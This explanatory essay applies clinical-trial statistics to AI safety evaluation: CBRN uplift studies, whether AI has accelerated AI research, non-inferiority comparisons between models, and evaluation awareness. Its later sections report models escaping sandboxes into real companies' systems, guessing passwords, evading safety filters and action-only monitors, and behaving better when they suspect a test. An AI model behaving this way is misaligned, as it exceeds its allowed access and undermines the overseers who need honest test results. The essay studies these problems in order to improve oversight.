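The preliminary test is weak because the groups are small. It misses a drift of one failure 83% of the time and a drift of two about half the time. Test-then-pool works better against a drift of three because the test usually detects it. Moderate drift does the most harm because it is large enough to distort the result but too small for the test to detect reliably. Chiam and colleagues warn that dynamic borrowing can't strictly control the false-positive rate.

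In Anthropic's case, the older controls had an extra day, so they may have done better than today's controls would, and pooling the two groups would then hide some real uplift. If Mythos Preview prevents two failures, a comparison with the six current controls would detect this about 52% of the time. Adding the eleven older controls would raise that to 76% if they were exchangeable with the current ones, but lower it to 43% if they did better by just one failure. AI in search results could have the opposite effect by helping today's controls. Because the two drifts oppose each other and their sizes are unknown, Anthropic did well to keep the control groups separate.

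Chiam and colleagues point out that dynamic borrowing can also pass on bias if researchers choose old trials after seeing their outcomes. A drug company gains by dropping the control groups that did best, but an AI company that wants its model to look safe would drop those that did worst.

Pooling is less risky when the control groups work at the same time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study with three groups. One planned with AI from the start, one planned without it throughout, and a crossover group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. The researchers pooled the two groups that worked without AI on the first day. They confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

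They also measured how much the crossover group improved on the second day. This comparison is weaker because nobody had a second day without AI, so some of the improvement could come from having more time.

### Better answers, but little change in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of biology questions and exercises, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts, who had used the internet but not AI, on three of the four sets with expert results.

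The study had two small groups. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own control. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI. The treatment changed halfway through, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the researchers made it available, but only 11% of participants used it. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

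Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with a small harm, no effect or a substantial benefit.

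The two studies used AI models from about the same period, so better models probably don't explain the contrast, but the studies measured different outcomes. Accuracy on computer-based tasks is a surrogate for practical ability, much as tumour shrinkage is for survival, and a person can have the right answer and still be unable to put it into practice. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

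A laboratory trial can also fail to find uplift because its tasks are too easy. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no benefit from AI, but even the internet-only group did surprisingly well. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, since hardly anyone in either group finished. Their results also don't cover the more capable models that companies have released since summer 2025.

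### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, including automated filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It had not shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but said it could no longer confidently rule this out for people with basic scientific training.

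This reverses the usual burden of proof in medicine. A drug company has to show that its drug works, so an inconclusive trial counts against approval. An AI company testing for a dangerous capability has to show that its model does not provide serious uplift, so an inconclusive trial counts in favour of safeguards. Under that rule, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not clear the models it tested, even though it found no significant benefit from them.

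A simple calculation shows why weak evidence can be enough. Safeguards are worth having if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that the model provides serious uplift, r is the share of the resulting harm that safeguards would prevent, L is the expected harm and C is the cost of the safeguards. If L is 10,000 times C and the safeguards prevent half the harm, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 0.02%.

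Someone could use the same formula to justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster. The company therefore needs some evidence that p is not negligible, and it has to weigh the harms of the restriction, which include blocking legitimate scientists. Anthropic limits those harms by keeping the filters narrow and exempting some users. Ho and Berg reviewed the tests that AI companies were using at the time. They concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought the danger was plausible enough that Anthropic's decision was largely justified.

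Ruling out serious uplift would take a much larger trial. Suppose that novices succeed at the laboratory control group's rate of 6.6%, with or without AI. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Companies have continued to base decisions on dangerous capabilities they can't rule out. Later in 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model was below the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI has applied the same reasoning to hacking, concluding that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

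## Has AI sped up AI research? Comparing progress with its earlier trend

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. Measuring how much this speeds up their research would require a second laboratory with the same staff and computers but no AI, and no such laboratory exists. Companies therefore compare their current rate of progress with their earlier rate, which serves as a historical control.

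### Thresholds based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model crossed it if it could either replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, which Anthropic described as two years of progress in one. The danger is a feedback loop in which better models help produce even better ones, and the company wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop.

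OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar test, which is met if a generational improvement takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Like the 2021 baseline for biological risk, it compares progress with a fixed past year. A fivefold speed-up would be much harder than a doubling to explain by extra staff or computers. OpenAI's test therefore comes closer to meeting condition 2, a large effect, but it would also give a later warning.

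Anthropic counts only the acceleration that AI causes, because hiring more people or buying more computers could also speed up progress. It therefore has to measure whether progress has accelerated and then work out why.

### One score from many benchmarks

Anthropic introduced its measurement in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. No single test can track progress for long, because models soon score close to 100%. Anthropic therefore adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score, and called its version the AECI. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on the same scale. In a common form,

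expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and k is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians look for the values that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

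Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and k is 0.2. A model with a capability of 160 should score 88%, one at 170 should score 98%, and one at 180 should score 99.8%. The last two scores are so close that the test can hardly distinguish those models. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's AECI was uncertain.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, and outsiders can't rerun a calculation that uses internal benchmarks. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months.

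### The slope ratio

Anthropic plots each record-setting model's score against its date. It draws one straight line through the models before a chosen breakpoint and another through those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The three breakpoints it tried gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
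| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, but the later ones differ widely because they cover very little time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview, so a moderate jump between them works out to a very high annual rate.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that every model up to the breakpoint lies on an old trend of b points a year, and that a single new model appears T years later, J points above that trend. Then

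slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × T)

In the card for its next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated that scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. The gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9 (95% confidence interval 156.2 to 162.8), so the gap could plausibly be about 3 to 10 points.

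| Jump above the old trend | Breakpoint 2 months earlier | 4.5 months earlier | 12 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 points | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5.8 points | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 9.7 points | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

These ratios differ from the published ones because Anthropic fitted its lines to the actual scores. Still, the same model can seem to have raised the pace by from a fifth to more than fivefold. If Anthropic had announced this model a month later with the same score, the ratio of 3.6 would have been 2.4.

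Choosing the breakpoint by a fixed rule would stop researchers from picking a convenient one. Epoch AI compared seven possible shapes for the trend in AI capabilities, and for one of them it used a statistical criterion that penalises complexity to decide whether the trend had a breakpoint. But researchers can't learn much about a new slope from one model, whatever criterion they use.

### Interrupted time series

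Comparing an outcome's trend before and after a change is called an interrupted time series. Researchers might use one to study a new speed limit, with monthly counts of road deaths before and after it. A standard model is

outcome = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − t₀) + error

where t is time, t₀ is the date of the change, and A is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The old trend, a + b × t, stands in for the counterfactual. A one-off jump appears in c and a change of slope in d. With only one model after the breakpoint, researchers cannot tell a jump from a change of slope. The difference matters because a feedback loop should keep raising the slope, while a single good idea might only cause a jump.

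The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change. Researchers studying a new speed limit know the date it took effect and can check this assumption in a neighbouring region that kept its old limit. AI assistance has no clear starting date because it arrived gradually, and the other leading developers can't serve as a comparison because they use it too.

Other causes of progress also changed over the same period. In this invented example, a company's rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and two different explanations fit the increase.

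| Source of progress (points a year) | Before | After, if AI helped little | After, if AI caused the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Researchers' own work | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Help from AI | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 30 |

The capability scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the company, such as computing budgets, staff numbers and records of who did what.

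### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons why AI had not caused a doubling.

The most direct argument against crediting AI with the jump is that human researchers made the advances behind it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that the weaker models available at the time had not helped significantly. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and if these researchers made the same mistake, AI's real contribution was even smaller. But researchers asked about a breakthrough might forget the routine coding that AI did along the way. Anthropic considers the advances too sensitive to publish and gave further details only to external reviewers, so other readers can't check this account.

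Anthropic also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models. This argument is correct, and outsiders can check it without confidential information. But it shows only that Mythos Preview did not cause the acceleration. If AI did cause it, Anthropic's earlier models had already crossed the threshold. The argument also implies that the slope ratio can detect a feedback loop only after the next model exists.

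A third argument is that higher productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It gave no formula, but suppose that

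speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^s

If it takes a 40-fold gain to double the speed of progress, s is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Other values of s give very different results.

| s | Speed-up from a fourfold productivity gain | Productivity gain needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 | About 40-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7-fold |
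| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4-fold |

The argument is sound in principle, but Anthropic did not publish its estimate of s, and a moderately higher value would put the company at the threshold. The survey is also weak evidence, although if staff overestimated their gains, Anthropic's conclusion is more likely to be right.

Anthropic staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, which causes some selection bias. Looking for major discoveries can also miss many small time savings, which might account for most of AI's effect. Outsiders can't check these cases.

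### What later models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This suggests that whatever caused the jump had not raised the scores of all of Anthropic's models. It does not rule out that Mythos Preview sped up research, because staff had been able to use it for only about seven weeks.

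Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates the ratio only from models that set a new high. Ten ordinary models released after an exceptional one would not change it either.

Mythos 5 did set a new high in June. Anthropic gave it a score of 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), a gain of 2.4 points over Mythos Preview in nine weeks. That is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had caused a one-off jump and that progress had then continued at its former pace. The scores fit that explanation well, but they are too imprecise to confirm it. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a rate of 40 points a year would also fit.

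Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the threshold for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It described Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". This is less reassuring than it may seem, because the current trend already includes help from AI, and a model could be in line with it even if AI had already doubled the rate of progress.

For its own assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. That judgment concerns whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers, and a model can double the pace of progress without replacing them.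 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had just published evidence of a near doubling.

### An estimate from inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models. METR compared the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

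| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

This is better evidence than the April slope ratio because it covers a longer period and more models. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

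A one-off jump could still account for part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at the first Mythos model. The data then fitted a slope 1.63 times the old one. This informal exercise shows that allowing for a jump can lower the estimated acceleration without eliminating it.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current increase, although Lorica notes that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't test this judgement properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

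Whether these figures meet Anthropic's threshold depends on its wording. In April, Anthropic looked for a doubling of the pace caused by AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is short of a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that since July the policy has required overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 is too close to two to rule that out. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

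In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

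### Can a steady pace rule out help from AI?

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that if overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it either. This holds only if progress without AI would have continued at the old rate. That rate could have fallen, because easy ideas run out, and Anthropic itself expects diminishing returns from research effort. Comparing the pace with AI to the pace there would have been without it gives

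AI's speed-up = observed pace / pace without AI

with both measured relative to the old pace.

| Pace without AI | AI's speed-up if the observed pace is unchanged | AI's speed-up if the observed pace is 1.9 times the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 125% of the old pace | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.8 |

If AI doubled the pace of research, the overall pace would stay steady only if the pace without AI fell by half. That is unlikely within a few months at a company that is adding staff and computers, so a steady pace over that time is good evidence against a sudden AI-driven doubling, provided the scores are precise enough to show one. It is poor evidence against smaller effects, since a fall of a quarter would hide a speed-up of 1.3 times. Over several years, the pace without AI could plausibly fall by half, so a steady pace is then poor evidence against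 a doubling too.

Anthropic could estimate the pace of progress without AI by randomly assigning some research projects to stop using it for a few weeks. Its staff might refuse, as many of METR's developers did. If they agreed, the trial would measure how much AI raises researchers' productivity, but Anthropic would still need a reliable value of s to calculate how much that speeds up progress.

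## Judging a new model's safety against its predecessors

AI companies sometimes argue that a new model is safe enough because it tests no worse than earlier models, which many people have used without a catastrophe. The earlier models are the control, and the company is trying to show that the new one is about as safe, not safer. Such claims are harder to support than most of the medical claims described so far.

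In July 2026 Anthropic applied this argument to misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and "does not appear to have more concerning alignment properties". Anthropic therefore did not think the risk had increased. It also skipped human-participant trials on biological risk because Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 in that area. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which was already available.

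For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the comparison was more favourable. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model showed "a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests". A sandbox is a sealed computer environment where a model can act without affecting anything outside. But Anthropic could not argue that Mythos 5.2 was no more capable than its predecessor, because METR had found it substantially more capable.

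### Non-inferiority and its margin

The claim that a new model is no worse than the last is one of non-inferiority, so it needs a margin. Suppose an old drug cures 70% of patients, and a new one is easier to take. Doctors might accept the new drug if it cures at most 5 points fewer, and those 5 points are the margin. The trial must then show that

old cure rate − new cure rate < margin

with the whole confidence interval for the difference below the margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a very small trial will nearly always find none.

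In one set of tests, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The improvement over Mythos 5 is clear, but whether the tests show that Mythos 5.2 is at least as good as Opus 5.5 depends on the number of scenarios.

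| Scenarios per model | 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.2 compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 points better to 4.7 worse |
| 300 | 3.0 points better to 2.6 worse |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points better to 1.3 worse |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points better to 0.3 worse |

With a margin of 2 points, 1,000 scenarios would be enough and 300 would not. The margin should depend on how much extra risk people are willing to accept, so a company has to choose it before seeing the results. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not do this for biological risk. He wants to know what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the next threshold.

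The FDA advises against testing non-inferiority with an external control. Drift in outcomes over time only has to exceed the non-inferiority margin to overturn such a claim, whereas it would have to exceed the whole benefit to overturn a claim of large benefit. Suppose the old drug cured 70% of patients ten years ago and the new drug cures 70% today, so they look equally good. But if better nursing would have raised the old drug's cure rate to 80% by now, the new drug is ten points worse.

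Careless work also favours a company trying to show that its drug is no worse than another, because random grading errors and skipped doses tend to make two treatments look alike. The same problems hurt a company trying to show that its drug is better.

### Whether the test could have found a difference

Even a large trial with a concurrent control can fail to tell a good treatment from a bad one. Antidepressants that work often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials. If a new antidepressant and an old one do equally well, both may have worked, or neither may have worked in those patients. A trial that could have detected a difference has assay sensitivity. Researchers can check for it by adding a placebo group and seeing whether the old drug beats the placebo.

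In a safety test, a model known to misbehave can serve as the placebo, as Mythos 5 did in the sandbox tests. Its 39% rate shows that the scenarios can elicit this behaviour in at least one model. Without that result, the low rates for the two newer models might only have meant that the scenarios gave them little incentive to misbehave.

Other tests have lost their sensitivity. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, but Opus 5 passed the highest human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Recent models score so well on most of them that further improvement would hardly show.

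A longer task can reveal differences that short ones don't show. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic then asked each model to run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs once and nothing the other time, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the gap, but they suggest that the automated tests failed to detect an important difference. The new model was weaker in this case, which was reassuring, but similar tests could also fail to detect that a new model is much stronger.

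The old model also has to be a good standard. In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. In July, it reported that Opus 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5. Six days later, it disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test, which made the July comparison less reassuring than it had seemed.

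### Five small steps

Small declines in safety can add up when a company compares each new model only with the one before, as small increases in uplift did in the earlier example on biological risk. Statisticians call this biocreep when it happens with drugs. Suppose the first model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios, and the company accepts any successor that is at most 2 percentage points worse than the last model.

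| Model | Misbehaves in | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | | |
| Second | 5% | 2 points worse | 2 points worse |
| Third | 7% | 2 points worse | 4 points worse |
| Fourth | 9% | 2 points worse | 6 points worse |
| Fifth | 11% | 2 points worse | 8 points worse |
| Sixth | 13% | 2 points worse | 10 points worse |

Every successor passes, but after five generations the model is 10 points worse and misbehaves more than four times as often.

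A company can slip this way without meaning to allow any decline. Suppose it runs 300 scenarios per model in each comparison and objects only to a statistically significant increase. It would miss the first step, from 3% to 5%, about three times in four, and would have roughly a 40% chance of missing all five steps. A direct comparison between the first model and the sixth would detect the difference more than 99% of the time.

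Results for Opus 5.5, released in September, show how hard it is to judge small changes. Anthropic reported that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election integrity results were slightly lower, "but within the margin of error". Chance could therefore explain the decline, but that doesn't show the decline is small enough to accept. Testing that requires a non-inferiority margin, which sets the largest acceptable decline.

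Anthropic's overall ratings of the risk from misalignment have also moved during 2026.

| Assessment | Month | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | July | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Low |
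| Mythos 5.2 | November | Low |

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its risk rating to "low". Anthropic was open about the increases, and a rating that never changed would be less believable. But readers can't tell how much more risk "low" means than "very low", or how many more increases the company would accept.

Capabilities can also increase gradually from one model to the next. In a research-planning exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, graders estimated how long people would need to reproduce the participants' work without the model. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Mowshowitz accepts that this one improvement probably did not cross the danger threshold, but he doubts that the method will detect the model that eventually does.

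One remedy is to set conditions in advance for relying on an old assessment. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4 closely and listed the conditions under which the conclusions would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic therefore could not reuse the old assessment for those two models, though this did not mean they were unsafe.

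### Running the old model again

An AI company that has kept an old model can run it again, whereas a patient from an old drug trial can't go back and take the new drug in the same condition as before. The company can give the old and new models the same scenarios in the same week, with the same graders. This makes the old model a concurrent control, so neither easier questions nor stricter grading can favour one side. The company can also easily check for slippage by running the first model next to the sixth.

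The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic updated a test of virology knowledge to support the settings of newer models, then ran two older models through the new version.

| Model | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | | 0.58 |

The update reversed the order of the two older models. If Anthropic had compared Mythos 5.1's 0.58 with the older models' previously published scores, the new model would have seemed slightly weaker than Opus 5 and slightly stronger than Mythos 5. In the rerun, it appeared stronger than Opus 5 and weaker than Mythos 5.

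Anthropic did not consider these changes in score meaningful, and it may be right. But in that case, a claim that a new model is within 2 points of an old one on this test would not mean much either. Opus 5 went from 3 points ahead of Mythos 5 to 4 points behind, a swing of 7, without any change in the models.

Rerunning the old model also requires choosing which software tools to give it. The old model with today's software is the right control for measuring what the new model adds. But the old model's safety record comes from use with the software of its own time. So even when a rerun makes the test results concurrent, the record of use without a catastrophe is still a historical control.

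### A model may recognise a test

A drug works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, although patients and doctors may behave differently because they know about the trial. An AI model may recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the model also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

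Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as being sure of it, and a model might behave identically either way. But the possible effect is large. Let a be the share of scenarios in which a model recognises the test. Then

observed rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test. The table shows how often it would have to misbehave the rest of the time to produce the observed 3.1%.

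| Share of scenarios recognised as tests | Misbehaviour in the others |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

A model as badly behaved as Mythos 5 could therefore score 3.1% if it recognised 92% of the tests and always behaved well in those. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 did this, and the 96% comes from AISI's tests, not the sandbox tests. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the new model behaves better or is just better at recognising tests. Rerunning Mythos 5 on the same scenarios would not help, because the two models may differ in how well they recognise a test. The 39% would also be a poor guide to the tests' sensitivity, since scenarios that reveal bad behaviour in a model that doesn't suspect a test may not reveal it in one that does.

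Researchers can make tests harder for models to recognise. For Opus 5, Anthropic used real sandboxes and its own code, and drew on real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company. Anthropic still saw elevated evaluation awareness, although less than in some other recent models, and thought this was unlikely to have changed the overall conclusions.

Observing real work avoids much of the problem. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and a few to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. After one early version was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. All of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. The true rate could be higher, since monitoring can miss some attempts.

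Detection is getting harder as well. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the more recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. If monitors catch a smaller share of bad behaviour each year, the number of detected problems could stay steady while the actual number rises.

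### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the search this prompted. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests.

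Anthropic later found a fourth case, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, the testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

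AISI had an incident of its own after it deliberately gave agents internet access, to match what an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work.

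These cases are imperfect evidence about ordinary use because the testers had asked for hacking and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards that normally ship with them. Still, they show what can happen when the boundary of a test fails, and that a model doesn't always become more careful when it believes it is being tested. That suspicion may make a model behave well in a test of its honesty or obedience, but in a hacking exercise it may lead the model to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

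Rare behaviour of this kind is easy to miss before release. Anthropic found its first three incidents in about 141,000 test runs that might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a safety test with 1,000 scenarios would have a 2% chance of including at least one. The rate may have been much higher among runs that actually had internet access, but an ordinary test in a properly sealed sandbox would have no such runs.

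Anthropic's first search also missed a group of runs that turned out to have internet access. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, was among them. It had happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic found it. The company then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

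### What a record without catastrophe can show

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Mythos Preview, relied partly on the absence of warning signs from earlier models, including Opus 4.6. The January incident had already happened, but nobody at the company knew about it. The incident shows that a record can look clean because nobody has found the problem yet, though it does not refute the argument, because it was not the kind of hidden, long-term plan that the assessment was concerned with. Opus 4.6's record was also short, since the model had been out for only about two months.

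The whole field's record is also short. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale only since late 2022. By the rule of three, four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, which corresponds to a roughly 53% chance of at least one in any given year.

Counting conversations instead of years can make a model look much safer than the evidence supports. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would imply a rate below 3 per billion only if each conversation were a separate chance for things to go wrong. Most conversations give a model no opportunity to cause a disaster, and all copies of a model share the same faults. Even a rate of 3 per billion would allow 30 catastrophes if people had ten billion conversations with the next model.

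New models also do different work from their predecessors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models completed software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They are also faster and cheaper, so people will probably use them more. A predecessor's clean record on shorter tasks, with someone checking each step, is weaker evidence about long projects that nobody watches closely, just as a drug's safety record at one dose is weaker evidence about a higher dose.

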